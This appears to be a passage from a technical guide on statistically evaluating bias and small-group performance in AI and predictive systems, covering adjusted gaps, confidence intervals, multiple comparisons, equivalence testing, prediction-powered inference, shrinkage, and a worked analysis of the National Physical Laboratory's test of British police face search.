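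For insurance, the inputs did not generally explain the differences between groups. People with the same answers had different chances of being insured depending on their race and ethnicity, so a model without that information was slightly miscalibrated for nearly every group, and adding it improved predictions for nearly all of them. A provider would have been wrong to attribute the insurance gaps to case mix.

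The income model was also miscalibrated for the group labelled "Other", which combines Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Adding race and ethnicity as an input didn't solve this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted the group poorly because the data included so few of its members. This is a fault in the model that a provider can fix, unlike a gap that follows from the base rates.

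### How equal results can hide a problem

Suppose a classifier is expected to misclassify 2% of easy images and 10% of hard ones. Half of group A's images are easy, so its error rate is 6%. In group B, 90% are easy, so its expected error rate is 2.8%. If B's actual error rate is also 6%, the raw gap is zero, but a weighted comparison would show that the classifier does much worse on B's images than on similar images from A.

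It would not reveal a fault in the recorded answers. The best-known example is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose people with complex health needs for extra care. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the score underestimated Black patients' needs, although it did not use race, because it predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year.

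The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the threshold for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for costs in both groups, but it badly underestimated the health needs of Black patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The more accurately the score predicted costs, the more closely it reproduced that shortfall. In a simulation that removed the difference in health between the groups at the threshold, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

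Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of data, each with a different outcome to predict.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

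The choice of outcome changed who got help far more than it changed these overall performance measures. The company that made the score found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to try an outcome that combined health with cost, and this change reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

None of the methods above would have found this problem as long as testers treated cost as the correct answer. The tester has to compare the results with something closer to the real goal, such as the diagnoses, blood pressure and blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used. If the better measure is expensive, a provider could do this for a small random sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method could identify the least biased of the three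 outcomes using data from about 1,000 patients, but someone still has to think of the alternatives. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* therefore starts with whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate stand-in for what patients need.

The same problem arises outside medicine. COMPAS predicts recorded reoffending, which depends partly on whom the police watch and arrest. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that neither calibration nor equal error rates would prevent a system from preserving a bias already in such records.

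Even correctly recorded outcomes can mislead if one group gets better treatment. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) notes that a model can seem to overestimate risk because treatment prevented the outcome. Suppose two groups both have a 30% risk of illness without treatment, and treatment halves it. If doctors treat 80% of group A and 20% of group B, 18% of A and 27% of B will fall ill. A model that correctly predicts the untreated risk of 30% for everyone will seem to overestimate A's risk by 12 percentage points and B's by only 3. Lowering the predictions for A to match the outcomes could lead doctors to stop treating people who need it.

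### Whether adjustment explains away real disadvantage

One objection to adjusted gaps is that a difference in case mix is often part of the injustice. The lesion classifier described earlier errs on 30% of dim photographs and 5% of good ones. If 40% of dark-skinned patients attend clinics with poor lighting, compared with 10% of light-skinned patients, the error rates are 15% and 7.5%, respectively. Adjusting for lighting removes the whole gap, so the provider can truthfully report that the classifier treats similar photographs alike, even though dark-skinned patients still get wrong results twice as often.

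The objection that providers could misuse adjustment is correct, but adjustment is still useful. The adjusted result shows that better lamps, or a check that rejects dim photographs, would help, so a provider that publishes only the raw figure may choose the wrong remedy. The raw figure is also needed because it shows how much harm there is to prevent, and a provider hides that harm by publishing only the adjusted one.

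The choice of variables to adjust for needs a justification for the same reason. Adjusting for age is easy to defend if a disease is harder to detect in older people. Adjusting for the clinic or the camera helps find a cause, but it can't excuse the gap, because the provider could have required better equipment. Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for the insurer's medical guideline, since some guidelines produce more errors than others. That is reasonable for testing the software, but if one group's treatments fall under badly written guidelines, its members still suffer the delays.

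Their report is a good model in giving both figures. The raw gap between men and women was 0.5 percentage points, and the adjusted gap was between 0.2 and 0.5 points, depending on what else they controlled for. They called the comparison by race inconclusive, because only 920 of the 7,166 cases recorded it. (How to judge such uncertainty is a subject of its own.)

Every report whose test data match the deployment should include the raw gap, because people will experience that gap and the deployer needs it for planning. Whenever the provider makes a claim about the cause, the report should also include an adjusted gap, list the variables it adjusts for, and give a reason for each. Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons as a complement to ordinary per-group results. In a purpose-built test set such as Sony's FHIBE, the mix of cases matches no deployment, and the raw gaps partly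 reflect how the team collected the images. An adjusted gap is more informative for such a set until somebody can weight it to a real population.

### Difference, ratio or worst group

A gap between groups can look large or small depending on how the tester expresses it. If a classifier misses 1% of cases in one group and 3% in another, the difference is 2 percentage points, but the second group's miss rate is three times as high. If the rates are 41% and 43%, the difference is the same, but the ratio is only 1.05. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts failures or successes. In the first example, the classifier catches 99% of cases in one group and 97% in the other, so the ratio of successes is 0.98 and the groups look almost equal.

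Differences are better for estimating harm, because multiplying them by the number of people the error rate applies to gives the number of extra errors. A difference of two percentage points among 10,000 sick patients means 200 more missed cases. Ratios are better at showing that a rare error falls mostly on one group, but they become unstable when the lower rate is close to zero. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men differ by a factor of more than 100, but the lower rate comes from a single mistake among about 385 men. A second mistake would have halved the ratio but barely changed the difference.

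A tolerance expressed as a difference can be too generous when errors are rare. Selvaraj and colleagues decided in advance that gaps of up to 5 percentage points were acceptable. With error rates around 6%, a group could have a rate of nearly 11% and still pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long an unnecessary referral delays treatment.

With many groups, a tester may want a single summary. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes the ratio of the highest group result to the lowest. Like any measure of inequality, this ratio can improve because the system got worse for the group it served best, as when the hospital ignored some of A's high scores. The error rate of the worst-off group can't improve in this way, so a provider that wants to reduce harm should set a target for that rate. But with many small groups, the worst result is often due to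 chance.

The safest choice is to report each group's rate, with the number of people used to calculate it, and let readers calculate the difference or ratio they need. If a rule requires a particular summary, as some hiring rules do, the provider can add it.

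## Estimating performance for small groups

A group's error rate is hard to interpret without the number of cases it is based on. If a lesion classifier makes no errors on 60 patients aged over 80, its true error rate for such patients could still be near 5%. A system with that error rate has about a 5% chance of classifying all 60 correctly, since 0.95^60 is about 0.046. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without an error, the true rate could be as high as 3/n.

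### How many cases a comparison needs

Comparing two groups takes far more data. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and testers usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates. (The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power.) Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes about 430 cases per group. Telling 5% from 7.5% takes about 1,470.

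Only people who have the condition count towards a false negative rate. If 1% of moles are melanomas, a tester needs about 43,000 randomly chosen moles per group to get 430 melanomas. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested a model for predicting hospital deaths on patients from 30 groups defined by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had a median of 45.5 patients but a median of only five deaths. If a model correctly predicts four out of five deaths, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

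Large test sets have the same problem. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

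Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates where this "no-power" zone lies for selection rates. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it has to reject at least nine members of a group of ten before the difference is significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, even rejecting every member of a group is significant only when the group has at least 35 members. A fixed rule, such as investigating any gap above 20 percentage points, applies the same threshold to a group of ten as to a group of 10,000.

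### Intervals for one group and for a gap

The textbook 95% interval for an error rate p measured on n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. With no errors the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester knew that the system never fails. With few errors it can go below zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

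[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Errors | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| 3 of 60 | −0.5% to 10.5% | 1.7% to 13.7% |
| 12 of 60 | 9.9% to 30.1% | 11.8% to 31.8% |
| 30 of 600 | 3.3% to 6.7% | 3.5% to 7.0% |

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared interval methods on 80,000 simulated test sets with between 3 and 100 cases. Even with 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. The Wilson interval performed well at every size, as did a simple Bayesian interval that takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + errors and 1 + correct answers. For AUROC, *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models by group, replaces the standard interval method with another for groups of 50 cases or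 fewer.

All these formulas assume that cases are independent. The Stanford speech-recognition data contain 4,282 audio snippets but only 105 speakers, and a system that transcribes one of a speaker's snippets badly will probably transcribe others badly too. When Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's results before comparing speakers, the intervals became much wider. Treating every snippet as independent had suggested that race and gender interact, meaning that one combination of the two has more errors than their separate effects would add up to. The analysis by speaker still found differences by race and by gender, but no clear evidence of an interaction. For a small group, it is usually safest to treat each person, rather than each recording or image, as one case.

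For the gap between two separate groups, the interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Readers often check instead whether the two groups' intervals overlap, but this test is too strict. For example, if two groups of 400 have 20 and 36 errors, their error rates are 5% and 9%. Their Wilson intervals, 3.3% to 7.6% and 6.6% to 12.2%, overlap, but the interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points, so the difference is statistically significant. For very small groups, this formula fails in the same way as the textbook interval for one rate. The tester can then draw many pairs of plausible rates from the two Beta distributions and use the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

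### Checking many groups at once

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. In 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing 20 groups on three error measures takes 60 comparisons.

For the same reason, the highest error rate measured among several small groups is unreliable. If 20 groups of 60 people all have a true error rate of 10%, there is an even chance that at least one group will have 11 or more errors, a measured rate of at least 18%.

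The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups and a 5% level, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate then takes about 820 cases per group instead of 430. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

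The Benjamini–Hochberg method has the weaker aim of keeping the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on, and flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

The choice depends on how the tester will use the results. A tester should use Holm's method before publicly claiming that a system fails a group. Benjamini–Hochberg or even uncorrected results seem better for deciding which groups to examine more closely, because overlooking a badly served group usually does more harm than checking a few extra patients. The tester should then confirm the result on new cases, as with groups found by searching.

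Reports that show only the most striking groups need a warning that the displayed gaps are exaggerated on average. *meval* selects the groups to display by ranking them on both the p-value and the size of the disparity, which is a sensible way to shorten a chart of hundreds of groups but has this effect.

### Showing that a gap is small

Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a p-value can be evidence against the assumption of no difference, but never for it. Even so, non-significant results are often reported as if the groups were equal. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false negative rates across their 32 groups of patients, but the intervals were so wide that they attributed this to small samples rather than equal performance.

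Treating "not significant" as a pass also rewards weak testing, since a provider that tests fewer people is less likely to detect a difference between groups. But with very large samples, even unimportant differences can be significant. Error rates of 6.0% and 6.2% in two groups of 200,000 people each differ significantly (p = 0.008), though few people would care about the gap.

An equivalence test deals with both problems by reversing the burden of proof. The tester first fixes a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then assumes that the true gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes this test for insurance-style pricing models. At the 5% level, the model passes if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at 5%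 each. The table uses a margin of 3 percentage points.

| Measured gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Within the margin |
| 1.0 | −4.0 to 6.0 | No | Undecided |
| 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Yes | Within the margin |
| 6.0 | 3.5 to 8.5 | Yes | Exceeds the margin |

An ordinary significance test gives the first two rows the same result, although only the first is good news.

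If both groups truly have a 6% error rate, a provider needs about 1,070 cases in each to have an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin. A 5-point margin requires about 390 cases per group, and a 1-point margin requires nearly 10,000. Because wider margins require fewer cases, providers have a reason to prefer them. The provider should therefore base the margin on the harm the errors do and set it before seeing the results.

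Selvaraj and colleagues tested insurance-approval software for gaps by sex, age and race, using a 5-point margin and the stricter 95% interval. The gaps by sex and age passed easily. The gap by race was only 0.6 points (p = 0.80), and its interval, from −4.8 to +3.7, also lay inside the margin. The team called the race result inconclusive, partly because the test had a power of only 0.51. Low power makes a pass unlikely beforehand, but it doesn't make an interval inside the margin any less informative. Better reasons for caution were that the intervals extended slightly beyond the margin after adjustment for the medical guideline and one other characteristic, and that the few cases with a recorded race may not have been typical.

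Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the purpose of the audit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the priority is avoiding false accusations, from screening, where it is missing few violations. A regulator that wants to fine a provider should have to show that the gap exceeds the margin. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system can reasonably ask the provider to show that the gap is within the margin.

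### Testing more people from the group

The most reliable remedy for a small sample is a larger one. To measure an error rate p with a margin of error of m, a tester needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

Estimating a rate near 10% with a margin of error of 3 percentage points requires about 380 cases from the group. Halving the margin requires four times as many. Stratified sampling can supply these cases without enlarging the whole test set if the archive has enough of them.

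If only 200 patients from a group use a service each year, the tester can check all 200. That removes the sampling error from the group's rate for that year, but leaves considerable uncertainty about next year, when different patients will come. Combining several years of data helps if neither the system nor the patients have changed much.

### Correcting a cheap grader with human labels

Where the expensive part is establishing the correct answers, a cheap grader can stretch the budget. The grader might be a language model that reads chatbot replies, or an older classifier. The tester runs it on every case, has people label a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the grader's average. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

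estimate = grader's average on all cases + average of (human label − grader's label) on the sampled cases

Suppose the grader that overlooks harassment in Tamil flags 4% of 5,000 replies. Tamil readers check a random sample of 250 and find harassment in 20 (8%), while the grader flagged 11 of the 250 (4.4%). Adding the 3.6-point difference to the grader's overall 4% gives a corrected estimate of 7.6%. This correction removes the grader's systematic error, however large, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right.

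A bad grader can still make the estimate less precise. The usual safeguard is a weight λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on all cases − grader's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the grader's labels. The best λ is the covariance between the human and grader labels divided by the variance of the grader's labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that this λ shrinks the variance by the factor 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and grader labels.

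| Correlation | Variance that remains | What 100 human labels are then worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 156 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

If nine of the 11 Tamil replies that the grader flagged were harassment, the correlation is about 0.58, and the 250 human labels provide as much information as about 380 would on their own.

A grader can agree with people often even when its judgments correlate only weakly with theirs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged which of two chatbots had given the better answer and agreed with people 68% of the time. The correlation was only 0.18, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 3%. When errors are rare, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people almost every time but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed at all.

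To report results by group, the tester has to make the correction separately within each group. For example, the grader may understate harassment by 4 points in Tamil and not at all in English, and averaging the two corrections would make the system look better in Tamil than it is. Emmenegger and colleagues found a safer way to share information between groups. They use the other groups to learn how the grader's scores relate to human scores, adjust the grader's scores to match, and then correct the result with the group's own labels. The adjustment helps only if the relation is curved. They prove that only shifting or rescaling the scores gives no lasting gain over a well-chosen λ.

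The correction will still be very uncertain for a group with ten human labels. Some methods also use a model to fill in the missing labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) did this for predictions about hospital patients, and reports estimation errors 5.3 times smaller than with labelled data alone for groups defined by sex, 2.6 times for race and 2.4 times for age. However, the method appears to apply one estimated relation between scores and outcomes to every group, so it could miss cases where the same score means a higher risk for one group, as in some of the earlier examples.

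### Borrowing from other groups

Shrinkage uses other groups' results to make the estimate for a small group more stable. Its standard form is the Fay–Herriot model, published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. Statistical agencies face the same problem when a county has few survey respondents. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) mentions a map of adult skills in American states and counties made with such methods. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulatory guidance also proposes shrinkage for subgroups in clinical trials.

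The model has two parts. The first treats a group's measured rate, called the direct estimate, as its true rate plus sampling noise with variance d. The second treats the true rate as a model value plus the group's own deviation, and these deviations have variance s² across the groups. The model value may be the average of all groups or a prediction from something known about the group, such as the share of its photographs taken in dim light. The combined estimate is

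w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × model value, with w = s²/(s² + d)

Suppose a classifier errs on 12 of 80 patients in a group. The direct estimate is 15%, with a standard error of 4 points. The model value is 7%, and the true rates of groups typically differ from their model values by 2 points. Then w is 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 7% = 8.6%. Its standard error under the model is √(w × d), or 1.8 points, less than half the direct estimate's.

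With more data, the group's own results take over. The table assumes that the direct estimate stays at 15%.

| Cases in the group | Standard error (points) | Weight on the direct estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 8.6% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 11.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 13.9% |

The tester has to estimate s from the same results. If the direct estimates spread around their model values with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and sampling noise alone would produce 4, then s² is about 4.5² − 4², so s is about 2. This estimate is very unreliable when there are only a few groups. It can be zero, in which case every group is reported at its model value and the report omits any differences the model doesn't explain.

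### What experiments on task types found

In September 2026, Kawano and colleagues combined the two methods, correcting with a predictor first and then applying shrinkage. They used 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, for which they knew whether Microsoft's phi-4 model had answered correctly. In each of 100 trials, they revealed only 932 of these results, about 27 per type, then estimated the model's accuracy on each type and compared the estimates with the true accuracies. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of the errors but gives large ones more weight. An error of 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points of accuracy.

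| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Prediction-powered, λ fixed at 1 | 0.106 | 0.074 |
| Prediction-powered, λ tuned | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| Shrinkage of the direct estimates | 0.078 | 0.067 |
| Tuned prediction and shrinkage | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| The same, borrowing most from types in the same benchmark | 0.072 | 0.059 |

The weak predictor was whether one earlier mathematics model had answered the question correctly, and the strong predictor was the share of all earlier models that had. The drop from 0.082 to 0.059 is about what doubling the number of labels would achieve. For every method, the intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

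Shrinking the estimates for all types towards a common average, without a predictor, barely improved on the direct estimates. Most of the gain came from knowing in advance which types were hard. A tester without a similar record of earlier models' results should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the last row of the table shows.

The team drew a random sample of 10% of the ratings in PRISM, the set of conversation ratings used in the earlier sampling demonstration. In the quarter of the 63 domains with the least precise direct estimates, the 95% intervals averaged 15 points wide on the 100-point scale. Correcting the estimates with a language-model judge and conversation features such as length narrowed the average to 12 points, and shrinkage narrowed it to 7. These domains also had the lowest satisfaction, so they are where a company would most want the extra precision. The judge's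 scores correlated only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with domain averages, which explains why the judge helped shrinkage more than correction.

The best combination differed between the two datasets, so a tester has to choose one without knowing the true performance. Kawano and colleagues divide the labelled sample into five parts, fit each method on four, and compare its estimates with the direct estimate from the fifth. They then subtract the part of the discrepancy that comes from noise in the labelled data. The reported error of the chosen method was 7% too high with this subtraction, compared with four times too large without it.

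### What experiments on demographic groups found

The groups in those experiments are task types and combinations of model and conversation type, not groups of people. The main evidence on demographic groups comes from a study by Herlihy and colleagues and a later one by some of the same researchers.

Herlihy and colleagues trained a model on American hospital records to predict which diabetes patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, which gave them the true performance for each of the 32 groups, and then estimated that performance from samples of 5,000. They compared the direct estimates with two classical shrinkage methods and a third of their own, a regression that describes each group by its sex, age, ethnicity and clinical features and adds a separate term for the group only where the data support one. All three shrinkage methods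 were substantially more accurate than the direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 patients or fewer.

Shrinkage gave better estimates for small groups but did much less to reduce the uncertainty around them. The regression's intervals were reliable but at most 20% narrower than the direct ones. Another method, which modelled the hospital model's scores, gave narrower intervals, but these missed the true value too often.

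*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) estimates performance for a group such as older women by combining an overall effect, an effect of sex, an effect of age and a deviation specific to that combination of sex and age. The method was clearly more accurate than competing methods on hospital records and census data, with the greatest gains in small groups. On speech recordings, it performed about as well as a classical shrinkage method.

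The study also tested whether customers of the same AI system could benefit from sharing results. It trained an income classifier on Californian data, then estimated the classifier's error rate for each group in 50 other American states and territories, each with little data. Using summaries from the other places typically halved the estimation error, and reduced it in all but two places. A hospital that buys a widely used tool could do the same with other hospitals' counts of cases and errors by group, without exchanging patient records.

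### Whether shrinkage hides the worst-served group

These studies measured accuracy averaged over groups, and a method can improve the average while doing badly on one group. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates lean towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is.

Suppose the group's true error rate in the worked example is 15%. Repeated samples of 80 patients would give combined estimates centred on 8.6%, and the model's 95% interval, about 3.5 points either way, would almost never contain the true rate. If the provider had promised to act on any rate above 10%, the combined estimate would exceed that threshold only when the direct estimate exceeded 22%, which happens in about 4% of samples. The direct estimate would exceed 10% in more than 80% of samples.

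The statistical defence is that such a group should be very rare. If true error rates vary around their model values with a standard deviation of 2 points, only about one group in 30,000 should be 8 or more points above its model value. Unlucky samples are much more common. Among 20 groups of 80 patients, each with a true error rate of 7%, there is an 18% chance that at least one will show 12 or more errors. Acting on every direct estimate above 10% would produce about two false alarms among those groups.

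This defence assumes that one bell curve describes every group's deviation. The estimate of s comes from the other groups, which provide little information about a group with its own cause of error, such as melanomas on the soles of the feet. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the standard model gives two groups with the same sampling variance the same weight, even if one is an outlier and the other had an unlucky sample. It proposes a distribution with heavier tails, which pulls in moderate deviations strongly but leaves extreme ones mostly alone. That would help less here, because a reading of 15% from 80 cases isn't extreme. It is only 1.8 standard deviations from the model value once sampling noise is included.

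A better model value would help more. If the tester knew that most of the group's photographs showed the soles of the feet, and that the classifier also did badly on such photographs of other patients, the model value might be 13% and the combined estimate 13.4%. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) describes another partial remedy, which is to use intervals that draw on information from other groups but keep their stated reliability for each group separately.

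The best general reply is to publish the direct and combined estimates together:

| Cases | Errors | Direct estimate (95% interval) | Model value | Weight on direct estimate | Combined estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 15% (9% to 24%) | 7% | 0.2 | 8.6% (5% to 12%) |

In this row, four fifths of the reassuring figure comes from other people's results. The combined estimate is better for ranking many groups or forecasting the total number of errors. The direct interval should count for more in deciding whether a group might be in danger when the error is as serious as a missed cancer, because a false alarm then leads only to some further testing.

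A wide gap between the two estimates also shows which group to collect more cases from. In another 320 patients, the classifier would make about 22 errors if its true error rate is 7% and about 48 if it is 15%, so the new sample would almost certainly show which estimate is closer.

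## A worked case: testing the face search used by British police

When British police have a photograph of a suspect but no name, they can search for the face among about 19 million photographs taken of people in police custody. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test of the software. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the test and broke down the results by ethnicity, gender and age. The test found bias, and after police chiefs learned of it, they changed the system's settings and then changed them back.

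### How a face search works

An officer uploads a probe image, such as a still from a shop's CCTV. The software compares the face with every photograph in the Police National Database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring photographs above a set threshold. A trained operator looks at the candidates and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and looks for other evidence.

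The search can fail in two ways. If the person in the probe image is in the database, the software may not return their photograph. If the person isn't in the database, every candidate is somebody else. The laboratory measured the second failure with the false positive identification rate:

false positive identification rate = searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold / all searches, counting only searches for people who are not in the database

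Raising the threshold lowers the false positive identification rate but makes the software miss more people who are in the database. The rate rises with the size of the database, because every extra photograph is another chance of finding a lookalike. A reported rate therefore means little without the threshold and the number of photographs.

### How the laboratory tested it

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the software used for the police search. In 2022, 401 people from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets posed for the probe images and stated their own ethnicity and gender. Each person supplied about ten pictures, a mix of custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera photographs, and selfies.

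The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a portrait of the person in the probe image. In another 3,914, the laboratory left that portrait out, so any candidate the software returned was wrong. When the software couldn't process a picture, the laboratory counted the search as returning nobody rather than excluding it from the results.

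| | Laboratory test | Police use |
|---|---|---|
| Probe images | Sharp portraits, snapshots and selfies | Stills from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media |
| People in the probe images | Half women | Probably mostly men, who make up 85% of arrests |
| Database | 180,000 photographs, balanced by ethnicity and gender | 19 million photographs of people police have detained |
| Threshold | Five settings from 0.70 to 0.90 | Undisclosed |
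| Human review | None | An operator and an investigating officer |

The probe images are the most serious mismatch. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook blurred pictures. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. This result is excellent, but it is weak evidence of how well the software would match a blurred face from a doorbell camera. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so police may need a different threshold for poorer images.

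### Results by group and threshold

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 2.7% overall but varied widely between groups. The table shows approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the National Physical Laboratory's standard errors.

| Group | People | False positive identification rate | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.8% to 6.2% |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 2.6% to 8.4% |
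| White | 168 | 0.04% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 1.2% to 4.8% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 1.0% to 9.6% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 4.8% to 15.0% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0% to 1.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0% to 0.3% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | |

The interval for Black women is about twice as wide as it would be if their roughly 590 pictures were independent. Some women's pictures seem to have produced false matches repeatedly, so the 590 pictures carry only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

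The laboratory did not correct for the number of comparisons. With Holm's correction for its 12 main comparisons, the false-positive gaps by ethnicity, by age, and between Black women and Black men remain significant, but the overall gap between women and men does not.

The threshold changes these gaps enormously.

| Threshold | Right person found | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
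| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

When the match threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white women grows from about 10 percentage points to 57, while the ratio between them falls from around 100 to less than 5. The hundredfold ratio, which the press quoted, depends on a single white woman. At 0.80, the rate for white women equals its standard error, which happens when only one person in a group has any false positives. Without her, the gap would still be about 10 points.

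At 0.90 the software produced no false positives, but it found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved or a missing person unidentified, though it doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, have refused to disclose the threshold police use. But the Home Office reports that at that threshold the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that person was in the database. At a threshold of 0.85 the figure was 97.4%, so police probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

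### The share of women behind the 5.5%

The 5.5% rate for Black people combines 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, so it depends on how many of the people tested were women. If w is the share of women, then

5.5 = 9.9w + 0.4(1 − w), so w = 5.1 / 9.5 = 54%

The laboratory's counts confirm this, since 60 of the 111 Black participants were women.

Police probably search for far fewer women. In the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory uses as a more realistic mix, women account for 5,371 of 50,907 arrests of Black people, or 10.6%. With that share of women, the rate for Black people would be 0.106 × 9.9% + 0.894 × 0.4%, or 1.4%, about a quarter of the published figure.

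| Group | Women in the test | Rate in the test | Women among arrests | Rate with the arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 54% | 4.0% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Black | 54% | 5.5% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| White | 49% | 0.04% | 16.1% | 0.01% |

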